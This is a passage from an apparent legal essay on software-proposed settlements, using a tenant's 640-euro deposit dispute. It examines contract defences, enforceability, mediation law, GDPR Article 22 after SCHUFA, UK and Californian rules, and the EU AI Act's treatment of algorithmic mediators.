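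### When the tenant learns about the 1,300 euros

Three weeks after the landlord pays, an adviser at a tenants' association tells the tenant that a court would probably have awarded 1,300 euros. She wants to undo the settlement. Contract law offers four main defences, but none is likely to work on these facts.

She could argue that she made a mistake, but people settle because they are unsure what a claim is worth, and courts normally treat the risk of guessing wrong as part of the bargain. In *Kyle Bay v Underwriters* (2007), a nightclub owner who was mistaken about its insurance policy had settled a fire claim for about a third less than it was probably worth. The English Court of Appeal held the owner to the settlement. German law makes a settlement void if both sides took a false fact for granted and would have had no dispute had they known the truth. The size of the likely award doesn't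 count as such a fact, because it was part of what they were arguing about.

Misrepresentation is a more promising ground if somebody lied. If the landlord uploaded a forged invoice for repainting and the tenant accepted the proposal because of it, she could probably get out of the agreement. If he only kept quiet about the strength of her case, she probably couldn't, since opponents in a negotiation don't usually have to advise each other.

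A false statement by the platform is harder to deal with. Suppose the platform described 640 euros as "what a court would award". The platform is not a party to the settlement, and in many legal systems an outsider's false statement undoes a contract only if the other party knew or should have known about it. The landlord may have believed the description too, in which case the settlement would stand, though the tenant might have a claim against the platform. If the platform showed 640 euros with no explanation, it is hard to identify any false statement.

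Standard clauses can make this defence even weaker. The Law Society of Ireland's *The Singapore Convention* suggests that a settlement agreement might include a clause confirming that the parties understand the terms and that the agreement contains every material representation made during the mediation. The clause is suggested for commercial disputes, where lawyers can check whether the confirmation is true. A platform could easily copy such a clause into the text above the "accept" button, where few tenants would check it, although consumer law might limit its effect.

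Duress requires an improper threat or similar pressure. "Sue me if you like" is not enough, and the tenant's need for money by Monday usually isn't either, unless the landlord wrongfully exploited it. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska* (1978), a shipping company had accepted $97,500 for bills of roughly $300,000. It said that Alyeska, which owed the money, had deliberately withheld payment while knowing that the shipping company faced bankruptcy. Alaska's Supreme Court let the shipping company take this argument to trial. The tenant would need similar evidence about what her landlord knew and intended.

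The remaining ground is unconscionability, which in many courts requires both an unfair process and grossly unfair terms. She could argue that the terms were grossly unfair because she accepted 49% of what she was probably owed. The landlord would answer that suing was worth only 575 euros to her, slightly less than the settlement.

Some software failures would give her a better case. For example, if the software showed her 640 euros and him 460, they may never have reached an agreement. But a proposal that is too low, yet displayed correctly and accepted by both, doesn't fit any of the four defences well.

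### Why she would probably not try

Even if she were certain to get out of the agreement, and could do so for free, it might not help her. She would have to return the 640 euros and bring her original claim, which would leave her 65 euros worse off on average.

She gains only if the landlord then makes a better offer. He now knows she is willing to fight. If he is certain she will sue, the midpoint rises to 875 euros, 235 more than she has. Suppose challenging the settlement costs her 200 euros in fees and time, whether or not she succeeds. She would need a better than 85% chance of success (200/235) to make the challenge worthwhile, and the defences above give her a much lower chance.

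This also limits how much a generous law of mistake could help in small claims. Even if Parliament made settlements easier to undo, most tenants would still rationally leave them alone, because the cost of reopening a case makes a settlement final as much as contract law does.

### Turning the agreement into an order

Parties who want more than a contract can often have a court or an arbitrator adopt their terms. The resulting order or award is then enforced like any other, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Singapore Mediation Convention* explains.

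At British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a case manager first helps the parties negotiate online. If they agree, the tribunal can turn their agreement into a consent order. A party who doesn't get paid can then file the order in court and enforce it like a court's own order, without having to sue for breach of contract.

In the European Union, Article 6 of the 2008 Mediation Directive requires member states to let parties in cross-border disputes request that their mediated agreement be made enforceable. One party can make the request alone only if the other explicitly consents. The court or other authority must grant it unless the agreement's content is contrary to national law or national law doesn't provide for enforcing such terms. The court or authority does not check whether the amount was right, so an agreement to pay 640 euros would be enforceable even if the amount were wrong,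 because the payment itself is lawful.

Companies can use arbitration to make a settlement enforceable. Under the 2025 rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre, parties who mediate after starting an arbitration can convert their settlement into an award by consent. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Converging Paths*, such awards are enforceable in more than 170 jurisdictions. Lawyers are less sure about arbitrations that begin only after the parties have settled, because no dispute is left to arbitrate.

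A consent order or award can therefore look like the product of adjudication although nobody has found any facts. How much converting a settlement into a court order adds depends on what the law requires the judge to check. An Australian court must be satisfied that a division of property is just and equitable before it makes the order, so couples who take amica's figure to court get some review of its substance.

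### When the money moves by itself

Some arrangements need no order because software or a third party carries out the terms. Suppose a deposit scheme holds the 1,300 euros in escrow until the parties agree or a court decides. When both click "accept", it sends 640 euros to the tenant and 660 to the landlord. Marketplaces that control the payment can refund a buyer in the same way. A smart contract, a program that transfers digital assets when coded conditions are met, can carry out the terms without anyone approving the transfer.

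Automatic payment protects the weaker party in an important way by removing the risk of nonpayment. Without it, if there is a 10% chance that the landlord won't pay and that the tenant will give up, his promise of 640 euros is worth only 576 to her, hardly more than suing. Supporters of mediation have long argued that people keep agreements more readily than they obey orders. Fiss suspected that they comply more because settlements require less of them, which is plausible for a landlord who owes 1,300 euros and has agreed to pay 640.

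Automatic payment also makes mistakes harder to correct. Lehmann notes in *The New York Convention's Borderline* that some people may consider it pointless to ask whether courts must enforce decisions by AI arbitrators, since the technology could carry them out automatically. The legal question remains, because a court can still order someone to return money received under an invalid agreement. But the person who wants it back has to start the case, find the other party and pay the costs. Without automatic payment, the landlord would need the tenant's cooperation or a court's help to collect, which would give the tenant a chance to object.

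YouTube's copyright system has a similar effect, though the uploader never accepts a proposal. Laukemann's *Alternative Dispute Resolution and Artificial Intelligence* describes how its Content ID software compares uploaded videos with reference files from rightsholders. If it finds a match, the rightsholder can block the video or take a share of its advertising revenue. The uploader then has to dispute the claim, and can appeal only after the rightsholder has decided whether to withdraw it.

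### Whether software can be a "third person"

Mediation law gives some settlements extra force and keeps what people said in mediation out of court. Its drafters mostly had human mediators in mind, so it is uncertain whether these benefits apply when the mediator is an algorithm.

The main treaty is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation* (2018), usually called the Singapore Convention. It obliges participating countries to enforce international commercial settlements reached through mediation. It excludes consumer, family and employment disputes, so it would not help the tenant. It could help the two companies that agreed on 80,000 euros for a late delivery of machine parts, if they are based in different countries.

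The Convention defines mediation as an attempt to settle "with the assistance of a third person or persons" who cannot impose a solution. If "person" means a human being, the Convention doesn't cover a settlement that only software proposed. But lawyers often use the word for companies too, so the firm that runs the software could be the third person. Singapore's statute makes this reading a little easier because it replaces "third person or persons" with "one or more third parties" (Singapore, 2020). It is much harder to argue that the software itself is a person, since it can't own anything, owe anything or appear in court.

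Other parts of the treaty are compatible with treating the firm as the mediator. A company seeking enforcement has to show that the settlement resulted from mediation. It can do so with the mediator's signature, an attestation by the institution that administered the process or, if neither is available, any other evidence the court accepts. In *The Singapore Convention on Mediation*, the chair of the treaty negotiations says the definition treats mediation as a flexible process. The negotiators also rejected proposals to require a structured procedure or particular qualifications for the mediator.

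The negotiators left out settlements that parties reach on their own, because a third party's involvement distinguished a mediated settlement from an ordinary contract. A lecture published by the United Nations (2025) stresses that the third party is impartial. A court could reasonably conclude that a formula for splitting the difference is a tool, and that parties who use it settle on their own. Software that questions both sides and writes terms is closer to the third party the negotiators had in mind.

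If the Convention does apply, its safeguards have to be adapted to an algorithmic mediator. A court may refuse enforcement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards, or failed to disclose facts that raise justifiable doubts about impartiality, and the party would not otherwise have settled. A platform that earns most of its income from one of the two companies would have such a fact to disclose. But it is unclear which professional standards apply to a language model. Shin, in *The Role of Mediation Institutions*, suggests that parties could reduce the general uncertainty about these grounds by choosing mediator standards in advance. This seems especially useful for an algorithmic mediator, because the losing company can't show a breach if no standards apply.

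European guidance points towards a human mediator. The EU's Mediation Directive also defines a mediator as a "third person", and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) uses the same term but adds "impartial". CEPEJ's *Guidelines on online alternative dispute resolution* (2024) treat AI as a complement to human mediators, not a substitute. Like Katsh, they call such technology a "fourth party", with a different status from the third party. Yet they accept that alternative dispute resolution can run on fully automated tools and that new or hybrid forms may appear. A process run by an algorithmic mediator may therefore count as dispute resolution but not as mediation. The guidelines are not binding, but a court unsure what "third person" means might consult them.

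### The American "individual"

The Uniform Mediation Act, a model for American state laws, more clearly limits the role of mediator to individuals. The version published by Illinois (2014), in force there since 2004, defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation". It allows any "person" to take part as a nonparty participant, and the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act*, a bill based on the same model, defines "person" to include corporations and other legal entities. The drafters therefore had a term that covered companies but chose a narrower one for mediators.

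According to the comments printed with the Maine Legislature's bill, the Act does not require a mediator to have a special background or profession, and "conducts" expresses no preference for any style of mediation. An untrained neighbour can therefore qualify as a mediator, although no language model can.

The Act gives the parties a privilege, a right to keep what they said in mediation out of court. The definition of mediation requires a mediator, so if no individual conducted the process, the privilege probably doesn't apply. A mediation provider that uses Adri might avoid this problem by assigning a named person to each case. If that person reads the chats and steps in, they could be the mediator, and Dyspute.ai could be a nonparty participant. But if they have hundreds of cases and never open this one, it is hard to say that they conducted the mediation.

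Without the privilege, the parties still have some protection. Illinois law makes mediation communications confidential to the extent the parties agree, and a platform's terms can promise confidentiality whether or not the process counts as mediation. But that promise doesn't stop a court from ordering someone to produce evidence. American courts also restrict the use of settlement offers to prove what a disputed claim is worth, whether or not a mediator was involved. If the talks fail, the landlord generally couldn't use the tenant's offer to take 600 euros as proof that he owes no more, though he might be able to use it for another purpose.

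Confidential information can also leak through the software's suppliers. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, warns that companies that put confidential settlement proposals into unvetted AI tools risk having third parties retain them, and may accidentally waive the privilege that protects communications with their lawyers. If an algorithmic mediator runs on another company's language model, a private chat could pass through that company's systems.

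### How confidentiality can hide a faulty proposal

Suppose the tenant suspects that the software misread her photographs. To prove it, she needs the record of the proposals, the software's messages to each side, and perhaps the landlord's private chat. If the Uniform Mediation Act applies, the landlord can object to the use of anything said in the mediation. The photographs remain available, because using evidence in a mediation doesn't by itself make it secret.

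The Act has an exception for cases like hers. After a private hearing, a judge can admit mediation communications in a case about undoing the settlement, if the evidence isn't otherwise available and the need for it substantially outweighs the interest in confidentiality. But the judge can't compel the mediator to provide that evidence. This rule protects human mediators, who have to seem neutral to future clients. If a state extended it to the company behind an algorithmic mediator, the company could withhold the best record of what went wrong.

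In *Cassel v. Superior Court* (2011), a client said his own lawyers had pressured him during a mediation into settling for $1.25 million, less than he had wanted. The California Supreme Court held that mediation confidentiality barred him from using even their private discussions about the mediation to prove malpractice. California's Evidence Code defines a mediator as a "neutral person" and counts companies as persons, so a platform there has a better argument for confidentiality than one in Illinois.

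These rules cover statements that people make in or for a mediation. Even where the rules apply, the program's code, its test results and the company's instructions to the language model should stay outside them, because they are hard to describe as such statements. The company might call this evidence a trade secret, but a judge can let an expert examine trade secrets under restrictions, though a tenant with 660 euros at stake is unlikely to pay for the expert.

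Where no mediation privilege applies, the tenant can more easily get records that help her prove a fault, but others can also get the records more easily. If she told Adri in confidence that she needed the money that week, an opponent in another lawsuit could ask for that chat.

The philosopher David Luban, whose argument Menkel-Meadow summarises, objected to secret settlements because they hide the facts behind a dispute as well as its result. Menkel-Meadow answered that many claimants also want privacy, for example in sexual harassment cases, and that compulsory publicity would drive people to private providers. Her answer is convincing for personal stories, but less so for a fault that repeats across thousands of disputes, because the operator could disclose it without naming anyone. A tenant who receives 640 euros can't tell whether the software made a mistake or her case was weak. If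 ten thousand tenants compared their results, they could see a pattern, but they would have to know about one another and have accepted terms that allowed them to talk.

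## Whether an accepted proposal is an automated decision in data protection law

Contract law gives the tenant little chance of undoing her 640-euro settlement, even if she suspects that the software misread her photographs. European data protection law might instead let her demand an explanation of the proposal, ask for a person to review it, and contest it. But she has these rights only if her accepted proposal counts as an automated decision, and no EU court seems to have ruled on that question for an algorithmic mediator.

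### Article 22 and its conditions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article sets three conditions, all of which must be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

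The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score, so a calculated proposal of 640 euros could qualify too. The preamble to the GDPR describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their economic situation, preferences or behaviour. Software that estimates how badly the tenant needs the money evaluates such aspects. A blind-bidding site that averages the two parties' bids evaluates almost nothing about her, so its proposal is less likely to qualify, although her bid is still personal data.

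A process can be solely automated even if people are present. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it. By this standard, an employee of a mediation provider who could open the tenant's case on Adri but never does is not involved in it, while one who reads both chats and corrects the proposal clearly is.

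An accepted proposal has legal effects, because the landlord now owes 640 euros and the tenant has lost her claim. This is true even of a dispute over a 20-euro parcel. A proposal changes no one's rights until it is accepted, so anyone who calls the proposal itself a decision has to show that it affects people in a similarly significant way. The sums needn't be large. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month, and the CJEU applied the rules on automated decisions without suggesting that the sum was too small.

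### What follows if Article 22 applies

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a platform can break it even if no user ever complains. An automated decision is lawful only if

- it is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented to it.

The controller is whoever determines why and how to process the data, which will usually be the platform. This makes the contract exception hard to apply to the settlement, because the settlement is a contract between the tenant and the landlord, and the platform is not a party to it. The platform would have to rely on its own user agreement with the tenant and show that the automated proposal was necessary for that agreement. A company that sells automated mediation can argue that the proposal is the service it agreed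 to provide, but a regulator could answer that automation was not necessary because a human mediator could have made a proposal.

A court could run an algorithmic mediator under a statute that authorises it, but private platforms rarely have one. Most would therefore need explicit consent, and a click on "accept" doesn't obviously provide it. A tenant who accepts a proposal of 640 euros is agreeing to the amount, which is different from agreeing to let software decide, and by then the software has already processed her data. It would be safer for the platform to ask for her consent at the start. If the landlord is a private individual, the platform would also need his consent, since the outcome affects him.

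An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as information about health, only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a basis in a law that serves a substantial public interest. A proposal could easily be based partly on such data, for example if the tenant tells Adri that she moved out because of an illness and the software takes this into account. A blind-bidding site would avoid the problem because it doesn't ask for such information.

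So under Article 22, a platform with valid consent could keep using an algorithmic mediator, but at a minimum it would have to let its users give their side, challenge the decision and have a person acting for the controller step in.

These rights fit loans better than settlements. A bank that reviews a refused loan can grant it. But once both parties have accepted a settlement, a platform employee who finds that 640 euros was too low can't raise it, because the landlord has a contract and may have done nothing wrong. Human review would be much more useful to the tenant before she accepts.

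### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

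The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant, a consumer, had a low score.

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" because the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe anyone the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender, which makes the final decision, generally couldn't explain the score because it doesn't know how SCHUFA produced it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

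Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers whose customers make the final choice. The law firm's article isn't about dispute resolution, but an algorithmic mediator is also this kind of service provider. The ruling is much less clear about how strongly the customer has to rely on the output. The court gave no percentage, and a commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice.

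### How SCHUFA could reach an algorithmic mediator

The argument for applying the ruling to the tenant's settlement would go like this:

1. An automated output can be a "decision" even if somebody else acts on it.
2. It is one when whoever acts on it draws strongly on it, so that it plays a determining role in an outcome with legal or similarly significant effects.
3. A proposed outcome is an automated output about particular people, which the software computes from their personal data.
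4. The tenant and the landlord drew strongly on the proposal, since they settled on exactly the terms it contained and no other person examined them.
5. The settlement had legal effects, because it ended her claim.
6. Therefore the software's proposal was itself an automated decision.

The best support for this argument is the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU. A platform would probably defend itself much as SCHUFA did, by saying that it only makes suggestions and the parties decide. The parties don't know how the software arrived at 640 euros, and if this defence succeeded, the platform would not have to tell them, even though it could find out.

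The fourth premise is harder to establish, partly because there are several ways to measure how much people rely on a proposal. When the software can keep making proposals, parties can reject most of them and still settle nearly every dispute on terms it wrote. As evidence of how much parties rely on the proposals, a lawyer for the platform would cite the rejections and a lawyer for the tenant would cite the settlements.

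A better test may be what would have happened if the software had proposed a different figure. If it had proposed 590 or 700 euros, the tenant and the landlord would have settled at that figure, because both lie within their bargaining range. The software's proposal therefore determined how the parties divided the 130 euros between their limits, although they decided whether to settle.

This test also limits the loss we can attribute to the software. The landlord would not have paid more than 705 euros, so the software could have cost the tenant at most 65 euros.

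### The objection that she could have refused

The obvious difference from SCHUFA is that the tenant had a veto. In SCHUFA, the bank relied on the score, through its employees or its computer, and OQ could not overrule the bank. When an algorithmic mediator makes a proposal, the tenant is one of the people relying on it. Article 22 is a right not to be *subject* to a decision, and it is odd to say that someone is subject to an offer she can turn down.

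The article's purpose supports the same conclusion. It protects people from organisations that leave decisions about them to a machine. Someone who reads a proposed figure, compares it with her alternatives and accepts it has made the decision herself, as far as anyone can in a negotiation. If she compared them badly, the usual remedies are better information and the rules on unfair contracts.

Accepting the argument from SCHUFA without a limit would also have strange results. A shop whose software emails customers personal discounts would risk making an automated decision whenever a customer used one on a large purchase. The shop would need an exception for every such offer, and customers could demand that a person reconsider a discount they had already accepted. It seems unlikely that the CJEU meant this.

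Being able to decline an offer doesn't always take it outside Article 22. Under the 2018 guidelines, automated pricing can significantly affect someone if the price is so high that it effectively prevents them from buying, even though nobody has to pay it. But the harm in that example comes from being unable to get something, while the tenant's complaint is about terms she accepted.

Another answer is that only human involvement on the platform's side can take a decision outside Article 22, so the tenant's click doesn't count. This is a reasonable reading of the article's reference to human intervention "on the part of the controller", but that phrase describes what a controller must offer once an automated decision exists. It doesn't rebut the platform's argument that the tenant made the decision, so no automated decision exists.

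A legal test can't easily depend on how carefully each user thinks. A tenant who simply trusts the software, like the people in the experiments who adopted an AI's answers with hardly any scrutiny, draws on its output as strongly as any bank. But if her trust made the proposal an automated decision, the same proposal would not be one for a sceptical landlord, and the platform would have no way of knowing in advance.

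I therefore expect the objection to succeed in an ordinary case where both people read the terms and could refuse without losing much. It is less convincing when the veto gives them little protection.

### When the right to refuse is worth little

Many traders will have software respond to proposals for them. Suppose a buyer wants 50 euros back for a faulty lamp, and the trader's software accepts the platform's proposal of 20. The software's acceptance alone makes little difference to the buyer, who can still refuse.

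The buyer's position is worse if the trader has instructed its software to accept whatever the platform proposes and reject every counter-offer, because the platform's figure then determines the most she can get. The trader relies on the proposal much as the bank relied on the score, and the buyer can't overrule the trader any more than OQ could overrule the bank. She can refuse the 20 euros, but a loan applicant can also refuse a loan on bad terms. This version of the argument is the closest to SCHUFA. It may still fail because the sum is small. The buyer would have to show that the trader's fixed offer affects her significantly, and she keeps her claim if she refuses it.

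Refusing can also mean losing the claim in practice. The worse the tenant's alternatives to accepting, the more the outcome depends on the software. Suppose she can't afford to sue, but the landlord doesn't know this and would still pay up to 705 euros. The tenant would accept anything above zero, so the software's choice now determines how the parties divide 705 euros instead of 130.

The CJEU considered what banks did in practice as well as their formal freedom to ignore a score, so it might also consider whether a user with a formal right to refuse a proposal can do so in practice. But the platform didn't make court expensive, so a judge might reasonably say that the tenant's problem is access to justice, which data protection law can't solve. The case against the platform is stronger if the platform itself created the pressure, for example with terms that bar users from going elsewhere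 once they reject a proposal.

### The four hard cases under Article 22

Article 22 would not cover the two companies that settled for 80,000 euros even if software had written the proposal and accepted it for both sides, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. A sole trader is a natural person, so a self-employed mechanic in the same dispute could have rights that the supplier lacks. Similarly, a tenant could have rights against a platform that her corporate landlord lacks.

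The tenant who has to answer by Friday is probably not subject to an automated decision either, as long as she can refuse. But the deadline makes this less certain, because it lowers the least she will accept to 275 euros, and the software now controls how the parties divide 430 euros. If the platform chose the deadline to get more acceptances, a court would have more reason to attribute the outcome to the platform.

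The marketplace user's position depends on the terms of service. If they only require her to try the software first, she is in the same position as the tenant. If they make the software's figure binding, the marketplace is making an automated decision, provided that no person reviews the figure and the effects are legal or significant. The contract exception fits better here because the user has a contract with the marketplace, but the marketplace would still have to show that the automation was necessary. Ticking a box to accept the terms of service as a whole is unlikely to count as explicit consent. Silence isn't consent under the GDPR, so a marketplace that treats three days without an answer as acceptance can't use that silence to justify the decision.

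The software agents are the most uncertain case. If the tenant gave her agent a minimum figure, she can hardly say software made the choice for her. If she only asked for "reasonable terms", the objection that she could have refused is much weaker. Her instruction might amount to explicit consent if she understood what she was allowing. She would then have a right to human intervention, but it isn't clear whether the platform or the company behind her agent would have to provide it. Each could say the other made the decision, which is the kind of gap the CJEU tried to close in SCHUFA.

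### The explanation she could demand

The Austrian phone customer, whom the court calls CK, wanted to know why the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The agency cited trade secrecy, but the information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

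This would suit the tenant. If the platform told her that the proposal would have been 690 euros had the software recognised the dates on her photographs, she would know what went wrong. A platform that uses a language model may struggle to provide this, because the model, if asked why it proposed 640 euros, may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the figure. The platform could instead add the dates and rerun the case a few times, since the model's answers can vary, to see what changes.

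Explaining a proposal can expose the other party's secrets. With a midpoint rule, the tenant can already work out the landlord's bid. If she demanded 600 euros and the case settled at 640, he must have offered 680. With Adri, an honest explanation might have to mention what he said in his private chat. In such cases, the CJEU requires the company to give the supposedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse. The authority or court then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

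For someone with 660 euros at stake, a complaint to a data protection authority could be more useful than a lawsuit because it is free. The authority could examine the software's record without the tenant paying for an expert. It could not change her settlement, but it might find a fault that affects thousands of others.

The tenant has some rights even if her settlement isn't an automated decision. Anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including data the company generated itself. The CJEU said that CK could use this right to obtain her credit profile. If a platform had estimated that the tenant would settle for as little as 575 euros, that estimate would be personal data about her, and she could ask for it. She would not necessarily learn how the software used it.

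### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations can now make most solely automated decisions without relying on an exception, as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

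The Act doesn't specify whose involvement counts. A platform could argue that a tenant who reads a proposal and clicks "accept" is a human meaningfully involved in the decision. The tenant could answer that the safeguards include human intervention by the controller, so Parliament must have meant the controller's staff. Under the British regulator's 2026 draft guidance, it also matters whether a person had real influence over the outcome. That test helps with an employee who approves everything, but less with a user agreeing to her own settlement. British courts can consider SCHUFA but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

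California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee of a large landlord who accepts every proposal under 700 euros without opening the file would not count as involved.

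But the Californian rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and only decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Returning part of a deposit after the tenant has moved out hardly provides or denies housing. Businesses already using the technology for covered decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

| | EU | United Kingdom | California |
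|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited without an exception | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | Allowed, with notice and usually an opt-out |
| Human involvement | Guidelines require authority and competence to change the outcome | "Meaningful" involvement | Understanding, review and authority |
| Effects covered | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant | A list of important services and opportunities |
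| The tenant's 640 euros | Probably not covered, but unsettled | Probably not covered, but unsettled | Very unlikely to be covered |

### The Digital Omnibus at the end of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amended article would have listed when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

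This would have made the contract exception easier to apply to algorithmic mediators, because a regulator could no longer have objected that a human mediator was available. It would not have settled whether an accepted proposal is a decision at all.

The member states seem to have dropped the idea early. In February 2026, the presidency of the Council, where their governments negotiate, circulated a compromise text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone.

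The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The main data protection changes concern pseudonymised data, cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) adds that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. Neither report mentions a change to Article 22, which suggests that the Council has not restored the Commission's version.

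The European Parliament must agree its position before the final negotiations can start. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments tabled by its members on the GDPR and electronic privacy alone. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reports that the responsible commissioner hopes for Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, while an adviser in Parliament expects the talks to run past February. Article 22 applies in its original wording until the institutions agree to change it, and Parliament could still try to revive the Commission's proposal.

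## How EU law on AI and on consumer disputes treats proposals

Because the tenant could refuse the proposal, her 640-euro settlement probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Two other EU laws deal more directly with software in dispute resolution, and they treat accepted proposals differently. The AI Act puts duties on companies that make or use certain AI systems, but the European Commission interprets it as excluding procedures that end in a voluntary agreement. The directive on consumer alternative dispute resolution (ADR) covers bodies that propose solutions, and from September 2028 users of these bodies will be able to ask for a human review if software influenced the outcome.

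### The AI Act's category for dispute resolution

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and allows "high-risk" uses on demanding conditions. *Clashing Frameworks* (Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira, 2025) sets out the main conditions. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage its risks, check the data, write technical documentation and register the system. A deployer, which uses the system professionally, must keep the logs it generates automatically and assign competent people to oversee it.

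Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. It also covers AI "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, limits this second use to proceedings whose outcomes "produce legal effects for the parties".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. They set two conditions for a system used in ADR:

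1. An ADR body is meant to use it in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.
2. It is meant to help that body research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts.

The draft joins the two tasks with "and" in paragraph 425 but with "or" in paragraph 434. The Commission states clearly that either task is enough for courts, so it probably intends "or" for ADR too.

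In paragraph 430, the most relevant to algorithmic mediators, the Commission concludes that a procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation has no legal effects for the parties, and that the AI system is outside the category. On this reading, software like Adri is normally not high-risk, regardless of how much of the settlement it writes.

### Whether a voluntary agreement has legal effects

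The tenant's settlement doesn't fit this reading well, because it is a contract that ended her claim. The Commission writes in paragraph 431 that a mediated agreement "does not generally have binding legal force", but it may mean only that nobody can enforce such an agreement directly, as they could a judgment.

A better defence of paragraph 430 is that the legal effects come from the parties' consent, not the procedure. Unlike an award, which binds the loser because an arbitrator made it, a settlement binds the tenant because she agreed to it. The Commission's explanation of the category supports this defence. The Commission defines ADR as "adjudicating" a dispute out of court, and nobody is adjudicating a tenant's claim if she can refuse the proposal. The Commission's aim is also limited to adjudication, since it wants people to have the same protection whether AI assists adjudication inside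 or outside the courts.

The wording of Recital 61 supports a broader reading. It refers to outcomes that produce legal effects, and an agreement that ends a claim is such an outcome. The condition would still exclude recommendations that bind nobody. The Commission also lists mediation and conciliation as examples of ADR, and mediation centres as examples of ADR bodies. Yet under paragraph 430, software used by these centres could be high-risk only when something gives the agreement more force than a contract.

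National law decides what effects an outcome has. The Commission gives the example of an agreement made enforceable under the EU's Mediation Directive. In Italy, a mediated agreement can be directly enforceable if the parties' lawyers also sign it.

But a provider has to classify its system by its intended purpose before selling it, when nobody knows which parties will later want an enforceable agreement. Suppose two platforms use the same software, and one adds a button for sending the finished agreement to a court. That platform is more likely to be high-risk, even though a court at least briefly checks whether its users' terms are lawful. Users of the other platform get neither this check nor the protection of the high-risk rules. Providers could avoid the rules by leaving the button out.

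Some ADR schemes bind only the trader, and in paragraph 432 the Commission treats this as enough for legal effects. Suppose a buyer wants 50 euros back for a faulty lamp and the software proposes 20. The software can be high-risk if the trader has promised in advance to honour any proposal that a consumer accepts, but not if the trader decides case by case. This distinction makes sense from the trader's side, because a trader who promises in advance gives up its veto. But the buyer can accept or reject the proposal in both schemes, and she knows no more about what a court would award when the trader is bound.

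Human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk under the AI Act, according to paragraph 70, but it can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so letting a provider escape that status by adding a reviewer would be circular.

This is reasonable on its own but produces an odd result together with paragraph 430. If the American Arbitration Association offered its AI Arbitrator in the EU, the software would be high-risk and the Act would require human oversight, even though a human arbitrator already studies the file and reviews every draft award. An algorithmic mediator whose terms only the tenant and the landlord see would not be high-risk, so the Act would not require human oversight of it.

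### Software that ignores the law

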